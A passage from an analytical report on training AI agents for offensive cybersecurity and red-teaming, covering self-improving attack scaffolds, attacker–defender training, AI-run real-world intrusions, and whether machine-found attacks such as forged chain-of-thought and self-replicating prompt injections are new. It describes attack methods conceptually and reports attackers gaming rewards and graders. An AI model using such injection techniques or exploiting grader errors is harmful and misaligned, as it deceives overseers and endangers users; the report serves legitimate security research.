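In group-based training like Tava's, where a group of sixteen failures teaches the attacker nothing, an attacker that succeeds 30% of the time wastes about one group in 300. For an attacker that succeeds 1% of the time, the share of wasted groups is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{16} \approx 0.85$$

Success can be rare even on exercises designed for learners. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 658 capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. Two capable language models tried them repeatedly, sometimes with hints, and together solved 274.

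Each attempt is also long. Zhuo and colleagues allowed up to 40 rounds of commands per exercise, and attacks on whole networks can take hours. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave attacking agents about eight hours on a practice network of 15 machines. In eight of the ten runs with one model, dropped connections and stuck tools ended the attempt before the agent captured more than one of the 27 flags.

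The trainer also needs a working copy of a vulnerable system and has to restore it between attempts. Zhuo and colleagues report that an experienced practitioner can take an hour to set up one exercise by hand. They had a language model write the set-up files instead, and 98% of the resulting systems passed automatic checks. This makes small exercises easy to reproduce, but the method starts from files that contest organisers had already published. A whole company, with its staff, settings and monitoring, is much harder to copy.

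A defender in a conversation changes only what it writes, while a network defender can rewrite code, change passwords and settings, cut connections or watch for intruders. Any of these measures can break something that ordinary users need, so the trainer has to test after every change whether the software still works.

### CyberEvolver

A program can check whether an agent captured the flag, but the check doesn't show why an attempt failed. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) uses a language model to diagnose failed attempts.

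1. The agent attacks a target, and the search ends if a program confirms success.
2. If the attempt fails, a language model condenses the record, lists likely causes and scores how far the agent got.
3. The system selects the most promising versions of the agent and writes several revisions of each. A revision can change the agent's general strategy, its rules for using the command line, the way it filters output, or its library of skills.
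4. The revised agents attack the same target.

All of these changes are to the scaffold, and the model's weights stay the same. The search makes at most 16 attempts per target, so Fan and colleagues compared it with 16 independent attempts by the unchanged starting agent. They used three benchmarks and four open models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. The table gives the share of targets solved, averaged over the four models. One benchmark appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without a description of the flaw.

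| Targets | Starting agent, 1 try | Starting agent, 16 tries | CyberEvolver, up to 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | 19.3% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| Penetration tests | 32.4% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| Real flaws, no description | 14.9% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| Real flaws, with description | 18.9% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

The average over all sixteen combinations of model and test rose from 29.5% to 43.0%. The "13.6%" gain that Fan and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 46%.

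Luck from extra tries can't easily explain the gain, because going from four tries to 16 added only 1.4 points for the starting agent, which had nearly reached its limit. CyberEvolver also used 17.5% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than the 16 tries did. In one contest exercise that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the starting agent used its whole budget on an approach that failed, while a third-generation revision of it succeeded in 18 steps.

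The size of the gain is less certain, because some of the test sets are small. The penetration-testing benchmark has only 33 targets, and one model's results on it account for the largest single improvement, from 8 targets to 21. The average gain over the other tests is 11 points. CyberEvolver also beat the best human-designed agent in each comparison, by 14 points on average, but the human-designed agents had only four tries per target. Fan and colleagues argue that more tries would have helped those agents little, since the starting agent's results had levelled off by the fourth try.

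CyberEvolver starts from the same simple agent for every new target and carries nothing over, so by a strict definition it is closer to search than to evolution. Fan and colleagues chose this design because they think security targets differ too much for shared lessons to help. They cite results from ACE, a rival method that refines written advice. With Kimi-K2.5 on the capture-the-flag exercises, ACE solved 34.4% when it shared advice across targets and 43.2% when it kept separate advice for each. However, the second version also had 16 attempts per target, versus four for the first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

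### Lessons that carry over

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that some lessons do transfer. Their June paper, *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, describes EvoHunt, a system that learns a playbook, or written procedure, for finding flaws in source code. The playbook starts as an empty file, and the model and its tools stay fixed.

An agent audits a program using the current playbook. An evaluator compares its findings with a publicly known flaw, and a third agent edits the playbook to address what went wrong. The old and new versions then compete on the next batch of programs, and the system keeps the better one. After 38 accepted revisions, the playbook had grown to 1,616 lines for an agent using GPT-5.4 and 2,177 lines for one using the open model GLM-5.1.

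Wang and colleagues used 813 security advisories (public reports of known flaws) from 2023 to 2025 for training, and held out 371 published in the first four months of 2026 for testing. They also gave the playbooks to two smaller Qwen models, along with a short supplement that helped each one follow the instructions.

| Agent | Who wrote the playbook | Target flaws found, without → with playbook | Found with a working exploit |
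|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 6 → 23 | 4 → 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 36 → 42 | 18 → 31 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | GLM-5.1 | 9 → 24 | 8 → 15 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | GLM-5.1 | 4 → 17 | 4 → 7 |

The smaller models' improvement is good evidence that the GLM-5.1 playbook contains usable skill, because neither model wrote it. The GPT-5.4 playbook helped them less, raising their totals to 19 and 7. It leaves more to the agent's judgement, whereas the GLM-5.1 playbook repeats the instruction to keep looking.

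GPT-5.4's playbook included guidance on when to discard a weak finding. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the serious flaws each agent reported beyond its targets. Without the playbook, 29.4% of GPT-5.4's sampled reports were false alarms, compared with none of 25 with it. GLM-5.1's false-alarm rate stayed at about 45%. Directing the search also had a drawback, since in 2–7% of cases the agent found the target flaw only without the playbook.

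The low hit rates understate what the agents could do, because a real flaw other than the listed one counted as a miss. The researchers later reported 28 flaws in 18 open-source projects that the projects or others confirmed. But each playbook comes from a single training run, so another run might have gone differently, and GPT-5.4 judged the whole test although it was also the model in one of the agents.

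EvoHunt starts with no examples in its playbook, but it trains on a large set of human-made labels. People found and described the 813 flaws in the advisories, and their descriptions determined which findings earned credit and so which edits survived. Wang and colleagues overlook this when they write that human knowledge enters the system only through their hand-written prompts for the three agents.

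Google's *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that share one underlying model and keep what they learn in a memory instead of a playbook. Some agents read the code and criticise each other's suspicions about flaws, while others plan an attack, run it in an isolated copy of the software and interpret the result. After each task, a language model extracts useful lessons: patterns that pointed to a flaw, strategies that worked or failed, and particular technical actions. The agents can look these up in later tasks.

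People gave these agents more to start with than they gave EvoHunt. The agents can consult material from two public catalogues of software weaknesses, and their memory begins with a few items from security databases and human experts.

He and colleagues removed one component at a time to measure what each contributed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system solved 59.1% of the capture-the-flag exercises in the benchmark Cybench. It solved 50.0% without its memory of earlier tasks, and only 17.5% without the ability to run its attacks and see the results.

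A second experiment tested whether experience could replace the human-supplied memories. The system worked through a long series of tasks that required reproducing known flaws. With no memory, or a fixed one, its success rate soon levelled off. When it started with an empty memory and kept adding to it, the rate kept rising and gradually approached that of the versions that started with human-supplied memories. Combining the human-supplied memories with continued learning worked best. All the tasks came from one benchmark, so some of what the system learned may be useful only there.

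Finding a flaw without being told about it remained difficult. On 40 tasks based on real bug reports, the Gemini 2.5 Pro version found 12.5% of the flaws, and about one in seven of its reports was correct. The version using the newer Gemini 3 Pro found 20% of the flaws.

### Training on existing exercises

Training on CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 exercises that Zhuo and colleagues assembled, changes the model's weights but relies on material that people had already made. The exercises come from contests held between 2011 and 2025 and are kept in an archive at Arizona State University.

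Because successes were scarce, Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 solutions that contestants had published online. They matched some of these to 150 of the exercises, removed the flags, and gave them to the two teacher models as hints. The hints raised the teachers' success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. They then deleted the hints from the records of successful attempts and trained Qwen3 models to imitate 486 of those records.

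The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of more than 300 test exercises on the first try, and training on these records raised scores by up to 9.9 percentage points over strong baselines. The training makes efficient use of very little data, but the trained model copies what worked for its teachers and does not learn from its own attempts, which Gao and colleagues would call passive learning. Published solutions help most on problems that somebody has already solved, so this training offers little reason to expect new techniques.

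Published solutions also make other studies harder to interpret. CyberEvolver's capture-the-flag exercises come from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and solutions to them may have been in its models' pretraining data. This can't explain why the revised agents beat the starting agent, which used the same models, but it means that an agent may have solved an exercise by recalling a known solution rather than inventing one. An agent may also look up an answer during the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to discard five of the 19 flags in their highest-scoring run on the 15-machine network because the agents had found published solutions online.

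### Practice networks with a defender

None of these agents faces a defender that responds to it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added such a defender to several cyber ranges, practice networks built to resemble real organisations' networks. Both attacker and defender were language-model agents issuing real commands. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender used either the same model or a smaller one called alias2-mini.

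With no defender, the attacker captured all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 flags on a larger one. A defender protecting a single machine made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. When one defender could control every machine, or each machine had its own defender, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

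These figures overstate how well the defence worked. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Scoring was based only on captured flags, so the defenders lost nothing by making the network useless.

Results were more mixed in two professional exercises, where the defender knew the whole network in advance and had a 30-minute head start. In one exercise, modelled on military intelligence, the defender reduced the number of machines taken over from all 16 to none. In the other, set on a company network, the Opus defender reduced the number of machines lost by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its pace with no defence. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for the company that supplied these two exercises, so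 both firms have an interest in the results.

Neither the attacker nor the defender trained, though a caption in the paper describes them as co-evolving. Each agent reacted to the other within a session, using abilities its model already had. The researchers argue that new models will strengthen both sides equally and so keep the test difficult. They may be right, but those gains would come from general progress in AI, not from the contest.

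### Training both sides

Researchers have often trained attackers and defenders together in simulated network games, where an agent picks from a short list of moves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that co-evolving agents were still confined to such abstract simulations. The best public exception is a 2026 student course project at Stanford University.

The two students trained an attacker and a defender in a network of four containers, which are isolated environments that behave much like separate machines. They had given each container several weaknesses. Both agents used Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and issued real commands, and reinforcement learning updated the weights of both. The attacker earned more points the deeper it got into the network. The defender gained points for closing weaknesses and lost points when the attacker got deeper or when its own actions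 took a required service offline.

The trained attacker stole login details in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the same model without training. It took over an ordinary user's account in 21% of episodes, compared with 2%, and gained full control of a machine once, which the untrained model never did. The share of the defender's commands that ran without error rose from 51% to 76%.

The results show that a small model can learn to chain several steps of an attack. They are weaker evidence for co-evolution, because the students did not train an attacker against a fixed defender for comparison. The attacker may have improved through practice on these four machines alone. Within an episode, the defender tended to repeat its most reliable repair, so the attacker may have had little pressure to find new routes.

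The experiment was also very small. The single takeover of a machine made up 3% of episodes, so the whole run had only about 30 to 40 episodes. The students trained each configuration once and didn't test the attacker on an unfamiliar network.

The students spent much of their effort on the rewards. Even with a defender to compete against, the attacker still needed people to work out which intermediate steps to reward. An early version collected small bonuses for valid commands by scanning the network over and over. A later one stopped once it had stolen login details, because the reward for the theft was large enough. The students had to remove or shrink these bonuses before the attacker would go further. But with too little intermediate reward, the model's commands degenerated into text that wouldn't run.

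No stronger public example seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though companies may have done such training privately. The published evidence for co-evolution on real software comes from this project, while the evidence for chat models and tool-using agents includes several larger studies.

### Automated attacks on real targets

Attackers can automate much of their work without co-evolution. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes how criminals used teams of agents for a mass password theft that took less than six hours to plan,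 build and carry out. The agents followed instructions written in advance, which served the same purpose as EvoHunt's playbook but did not come from the agents' own experience.

SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that as of September 2026 Google's threat researchers had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. The researchers' next report, on 16 November, described such a case. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that Google's analysts believe no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. A person still had to set the system up, since a configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys.

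The system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", combines several AI agents. It monitors widely used software and compares the code before and after each security update to infer which flaw the update repaired. It then writes an exploit for that flaw and runs it. The software's developers therefore already know about the flaws before the system exploits them.

After developers repaired two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. In August, Google counted 22 flaws that attackers had exploited before the developers knew of them, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. That total doesn't show how the attackers found the flaws or whether they used AI.

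Otto's account of the November report describes an attacker that people built to act without supervision, but it does not indicate that the system learns by co-evolution. Each new repair by defenders gives the system something to attack, but it could respond by following the same procedure every time. Otto does not mention any training against a defender, or any lasting change in the system after a success or a failure.

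## When an attack counts as new

An attack found by a trained attacker can be new compared with what the attacker encountered in training but not compared with what people had already published, or the reverse. Whether it counts as new also depends on how different it has to be.

### Four levels of novelty

SQL injection, the database attack that some experts compare with prompt injection, offers an example of each level.

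1. A new instance uses a known method on a new target or in new words. Someone who finds that a shop's search box is open to SQL injection may have found a flaw the shop didn't know about, but the method is decades old.
2. A new combination joins known methods in a way that nobody has recorded. An intruder might use SQL injection to steal a password and then use the password to get into an unrelated system.
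3. A new class of method works differently from anything on record, and other attackers can use it on many targets. Early SQL injection made a website display the stolen data. Somebody then worked out how to recover data from a site that displayed nothing, by timing its replies, and that was a new class.
4. A new kind of weakness is a flaw in how systems work that nobody had identified. The first person to notice that a database might run a visitor's typing as a command had found the weakness behind all these attacks.

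Whether an attack counts as a combination of known methods or a new class depends on how finely people sort methods. A catalogue with one entry for "pretending to be someone trusted" leaves fewer classes to discover than one with a separate entry for each role an attacker might imitate.

At any level, an attack can be new to the model, new to the public record, both or neither.

| | Somebody had published it | Nobody had published it |
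|---|---|---|
| The model had met it in training | Recall | Use of private knowledge |
| The model had not met it | Rediscovery | Original discovery |

An attack can be new to the agent that finds it, new to the public record, or both. AlphaZero taught itself chess openings that human players already knew, so they were new only to AlphaZero. An attacker trained on a company's confidential test reports could produce attacks that seem new to outsiders but that it had only memorized. Rediscovery is good evidence of ability, because a system that can reinvent a known class of attack unaided might also find an unknown one. Defenders have more reason to care whether an attack is new to the public record, because no one has prepared for an attack that hasn't been described.

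Researchers can search public sources for an attack, but they can rarely establish whether a model's training data included it. The strongest test would start from a base model whose training data predates the attack's publication. A weaker test would prompt the base model for attacks thousands of times, before any attack training, and check whether the supposedly new one appears.

### Fake chain-of-thought attacks

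Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates this reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red calls these attacks a novel class and credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering them. A footnote in the paper by Wallace and colleagues says the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and acknowledges that another team also found it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) published the attack in March as "CoT Forgery" in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

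The idea is at least six months older than that paper. Ye and Cui had entered it in OpenAI's contest to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by another participant, ndurner. MCML, a Munich research centre, announced one team's ranking in that contest on 27 August 2025, in *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

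Other researchers were doing similar work. The team in the Munich announcement had studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago attacked gpt-oss-20b with made-up reasoning that sounded compliant. Ye and colleagues also cite attacks from 2024 that faked a model's earlier replies instead of its reasoning.

Wallace and colleagues don't say when the early version of GPT-Red made its discovery. They wrote in July 2026 that they had trained GPT-Red's forerunners over the previous six months, which suggests that the discovery came in 2026, after the contest. It may well have been new to the people training GPT-Red, who may not have read the contest entry, but it was probably already in the public record.

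It is harder to tell whether the attack was new to the model. In controlled training runs, Wallace and colleagues observed that fake chain-of-thought attacks appeared only late, after simpler ones. This order is consistent with an attacker that was gradually inventing better methods, but also with one that had learned the idea from text it was trained on and did not need it until the defender learned to resist the simpler attacks.

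It is also debatable whether this is a new class of attack or a new instance of impersonation, which attackers had used on language models for years. The answer depends on whether imitating a model's reasoning differs enough from imitating its earlier replies.

### Self-replicating injections

A self-replicating prompt injection gets an AI agent to copy the injection into the agent's output, where another agent might read it. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI found examples on 27 June 2026 and disclosed them on 25 September in a post called *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. OpenAI had seen no effects outside simulations, and said it was publishing because the type of attack was new.

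But researchers had built something similar more than two years earlier. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on language models, lists Morris II, a worm developed as an exercise, with the date 5 March 2024. The general idea of a self-copying prompt was therefore public before GPT-Red existed. OpenAI's examples also don't show a working worm. As Cross points out, each shows one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

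OpenAI's researchers also gave the attacker the idea of self-replication. They started from the usual goals for prompt injection and added a requirement that the target repeat the injection somewhere others could read it, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The attacker only had to work out how. Models in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file examples. GPT-5.5, running in an ordinary coding scaffold, found the third, which led its target through a chain of messages. At least that example did not need a specially trained attacker.

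Only the particular routes the attackers found could still count as new. One example combined self-copying with a fake system warning. That combination may be new, but the evidence doesn't support a new class of attack.

OpenAI had made a similar claim in December 2025, when it announced an update to the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* attributes the update to a new class of prompt injection that the company's automated red teaming had discovered. Gizmodo describes one of the attacks, in which a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Hiding instructions in an email is the textbook form of indirect prompt injection, so this example is a new instance of a known class, and evidence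 for a new class would have to come from other attacks.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers often measure the variety of attacks by their text. A language model converts attack $i$ into a list of numbers, $e_i$, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $n$ attacks, the average distance between pairs is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

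where $\cos(e_i, e_j)$ is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A high $D$ means that the texts differ, but it can't show whether the methods do.

Suppose a library's AI assistant has instructions never to lend reference books. One visitor sends it a stiff memo in English, supposedly from the director, giving permission to borrow an atlas. Another sends a cheerful note in Portuguese, supposedly from the night manager, giving the same permission. The two messages share almost no words, and a measure of text similarity would rate them as far apart, but both depend on a false claim of authority. If the assistant could check who was writing, neither would work.

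A third visitor copies most of the memo but, instead of claiming to be the director, says that the atlas is no longer a reference book. By text score, this would be a near duplicate of the memo. But the method has changed. The message relies on a false claim about the atlas rather than a false identity, so checking the sender's name would not expose it.

The same problem appeared in real training. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) examined the attacks of an attacker that did well on traditional measures of diversity, and found that it often relied on a fairly small set of tactics. Similarly, the Core War programs converged in behaviour while their code stayed varied. Beutel and colleagues responded by rewarding the attacker for differing from its own past attempts, using a measure that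 concentrates on style and tactics.

This makes the score track methods more closely, but it still compares each attack only with the same attacker's other attacks. An attacker that used one textbook technique after another would therefore score high on diversity without finding anything new.

Sorting attacks into known tactics, as Liu and colleagues did with their list of 35, has a different weakness. The classifier has no label for a tactic outside the list, and will probably give it the label of the most similar known tactic. Counting the labels can show that an attacker uses more of the known tactics, but it may hide a new one.

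Researchers test whether an attack transfers by replaying it against other models, which shows how general the exploited weakness is. An attack that works on many unrelated models probably exploits something they share, while one that works on a single model may depend on a quirk. Neither result shows whether the attack is new, because old tricks can transfer too. Researchers can reasonably interpret transfer in opposite ways. Wallace and colleagues treat poor transfer between nine defenders as a sign of variety, because the attacker had tailored its attacks to each one, but they cite the fake chain-of-thought attack's success on a wide range of models as a sign of its power.

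Success on held-out tasks has a similar limit. It rules out mere memorisation of what worked in training, but it doesn't show that the attacker's technique is new. In the vending-machine test, GPT-Red had never attacked the machine's agent in training, but it succeeded by posing as a trusted administrator, a method con artists used long before computers existed.

Expert judgement is the only one of these measures that can compare an attack's method directly with the history of the field. But experts can miss earlier work, and they define classes of attack differently. For example, the programmer Simon Willison, who has a long-running blog series about prompt injection, includes in it a case in which OpenAI's models, during training, subverted themselves through their own summaries of earlier work. NIST's usual definition involves an outside attacker, which this case lacked, so the case could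 be a new class of prompt injection or not prompt injection at all, depending on the definition.

So far, the experts who call an attack new are often the people who built the agent that produced it. It would be fairer to give outside specialists a mix of machine-made and human-made attacks, without saying which is which, and ask them to name the closest precedent for each.

### Successes that are not discoveries

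A failed attack can also look new if the judge mistakenly counts it as a success. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, 2,000 of them succeed, and the judge counts 0.5% of the failures as successes. That adds 40 false successes, about 2% of the recorded total. If the defender then improves until only ten attempts in 10,000 succeed, the same judge records about 50 false successes, which make up about five-sixths of the total.

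When an attacker trains against a learning defender, the judge's errors matter more as the defender improves. Attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes are also the most likely to seem new, since nobody would have catalogued an attack that doesn't work. An attacker rewarded for these errors will learn to cause more of them.

Wallace and colleagues encountered an extreme case of this when they replayed human contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6. The grader recorded one success, which on inspection turned out to be a grading error. Without the inspection, that attack would have been an obvious candidate for further study.

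Ambiguous rules cause a subtler problem. In one exercise by Wallace and colleagues, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The researchers say their attackers often used such edge cases. A model that answers in Chinese on request has not obviously done anything wrong, so the attacker had found a gap in the rule rather than a weakness in the model.

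In another exercise, the defender had to produce correctly formatted data, and the attacker asked for so many nested layers that the defender was likely to mismatch its brackets. The judge would be right to record a broken rule, but the failure reflects language models' known weakness at counting and has little to do with resisting an attacker's instructions.

During GPT-Red's training, programs and language models check whether each attack is valid, and invalid attacks earn nothing. They check that the attacker changed only what an outsider could change and, in some exercises, that the text fits the expected format or length. For jailbreaks, they also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

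These checks examine the attack more than the verdict on it. The request for a reply in Chinese would pass, because it is short, sits in the permitted place and looks like something a user might write. The checks that rely on language models can make mistakes, and the attacker has a strong incentive to find them. The plausibility check might also reject a real discovery because it doesn't look like ordinary conversation. Wallace and colleagues inspected the results and consider the checks highly effective, but they publish no error rate. No check compares an attack with earlier work, so a valid attack may not be new.

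### Evidence for a new class

A convincing claim that an attack is new would begin with a dated search of prior work. The developers would record when the attacker first produced the attack and when its base model's training data ended. Someone else would then search papers, contest entries and attack catalogues up to those dates. For fake chain-of-thought attacks, even the date of discovery is missing. For self-replicating injections, a search of existing catalogues would have found Morris II.

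A claim to have found a new class of attack also needs to identify the weakness that makes the attack work. Otherwise, the supposed class may be a collection of phrasings that happened to succeed. Chat systems mark each piece of text with its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that fake chain-of-thought attacks work because models are influenced more by how text sounds than by these marks, a failure they call role confusion.

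One attack that used forged reasoning evidently depended on the reasoning's style and hardly at all on its persuasiveness. When researchers reworded the reasoning so that it kept its argument but no longer sounded like the target model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% of the time versus 63%).

The researchers then marked identical passages of ordinary web text as coming from each of five sources, and trained a simple classifier to identify the marked source from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marks. In a test conversation, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This figure was 83% with the marks removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's. In the attacks, forged reasoning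 scored 79%, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%, and the reworded forgeries scored 29%.

These scores also predicted which attacks worked. Among 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the theory because it pools the original forgeries with the reworded ones, which differ in style by design. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the harmful command the same and varying only the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command registered least as the user's to 70% in the group where it registered most.

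GPT-Red exploited this weakness without identifying it. Its reward depended on whether an attack worked, and its training didn't require it to explain why. People designed the controlled rewording and the measurements inside the model that revealed the reason. If fake chain-of-thought attacks are a new class, GPT-Red found one attack in that class, and people generalized from it to a kind of weakness.

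Finally, the attack should work on independent targets. Ye and colleagues tested theirs on six models that ordinary jailbreaks almost never worked on. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of them and between 17% and 52% on the other three, all versions of GPT-5. But OpenAI made all six, and GPT-Red's published targets are OpenAI models too, so a quirk of OpenAI's training could explain part of the success.

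The internal measurements also cover Nemotron-3 and Qwen3, which come from developers other than OpenAI. Across the four models measured, text written in a user's style but marked as a tool's output still registered as the user's with a probability of 76–88%. This is good evidence that role confusion is not confined to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't establish that forged reasoning would work against the others. Running the same attack on them would test that directly.

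## Whether such training makes offensive capability keep growing

It might seem that an attacker training against a learning defender would keep improving for as long as someone paid for the computing. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The contest supplies new training tasks without a human limit.
2. More computing keeps turning those tasks into skill.
3. The skill carries over to targets outside training.
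4. Defenders don't gain as much, or as fast.

Even if premises 1 to 3 hold, both sides could improve together while the attacker gained no ground. Premise 4 rules that out.

### A supply of training tasks

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, ran a far larger experiment than the Stanford students', training attackers and defenders on real web applications. The attacker plays a programmer who hides a weakness in a code change, and the defender plays the reviewer. The attacker doesn't break into a running system.

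Each exercise gives the attacker an application, a programming task and a place where a known type of weakness can occur. The attacker writes a change that completes the task and conceals the weakness. A program then builds the application in an isolated container, runs its tests and tries a ready-made exploit. The attacker's reward is

$$R = F\,(1 - q)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the change passes every check and 0 otherwise, and $q$ measures how confidently and correctly four defenders judge it. In other exercises the attacker writes a harmless change and earns more if the defenders suspect it.

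The attacker can hide the same weakness behind many different changes, so people don't have to write each exercise by hand. About 70% of the attacker's changes passed the checks, so it could learn from most exercises. Its evasion rate against the defenders as they were at the start of training rose from 19% to 37%.

The number of exercises has no obvious limit, but the types of weakness are limited to those people chose before training began. Each type needs its own exploit program. The exercises used 60 vulnerable places in one version of the experiment and 186 in a larger one. Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker learns to conceal known weaknesses and doesn't look for new ones.

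Models can do some of the preparation. A frontier model proposed 100 of the 186 places, and a program confirmed that each was exploitable. The larger collection also improved the defender, whose accuracy on unfamiliar applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. But this extra variety came from people adding applications and exploit programs, not from the two sides playing longer.

A contest may also offer less novelty as it goes on. In the Core War experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that the champions' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. They had partly expected this, because the archive of old champions, which prevents cycling, keeps growing, so each new champion changes it less.

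### Training, search and the starting model

An attacker's results can improve because training made it better, because it searched for longer during the attack, or because it started from a stronger model. Only improvement from training supports the claim that competing with learning defenders makes offensive capability keep growing, since longer searches and stronger starting models would improve results without any competition.

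Search is the easiest to isolate because the model can stay the same. Wallace and colleagues tested a model that they had instructed to attack but had not trained to do so. With the same number of queries to the defender, the model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made independent attempts.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined longer searches. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. More computing helped little on SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair benchmark, where nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 percentage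 points.

These gains become expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens $t$:

$$S(t) \approx a + b \log_2 t$$

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would require 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so at the same price per token an attempt would cost around $250. A serious attacker could afford that, but the trend must eventually flatten because success can't exceed 100%.

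The starting model also affects how well an attacker performs. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target using the same four jailbreak methods. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

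Newer models also make better use of a long search. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

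The evidence on training is more limited. GPT-Red beat its starting model, GPT-5.5, with the same tool and the same number of queries, and CoER's attacker improved against a defender that didn't change. Both results show that training added skill, but neither shows how much more ten times the training would add. Measuring that would require training runs of different sizes. In mathematics, performance in practice loops levelled off and then declined within fifteen rounds, and it is unclear whether a learning defender prevents this or only delays it.

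Wallace and colleagues expect offensive capability to keep growing, as each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust. This is plausible, but the starting model would also improve in each round, so rising scores alone wouldn't show how much the competition had contributed.

### What a small budget can buy

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how far a user could improve an attack agent cheaply and without outside help. Their budget was eight GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one H100 (a chip used in data centres) for eight hours, at a cost of under $36. The agent used an open model with 32 billion parameters. They compared five ways to spend the budget:

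- making more attempts;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure;
- training the model on its own successes;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

The main test used 36 exercises from InterCode CTF, a benchmark based on a contest for high-school students. The original agent solved an average of 58% of them on a single try. Within the budget, the best method, rewriting the instructions, raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%. This method resembles the scaffold revision in CyberEvolver but is simpler.

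Part of the gain comes from having more chances. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at an exercise, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts drawn from them succeeds is

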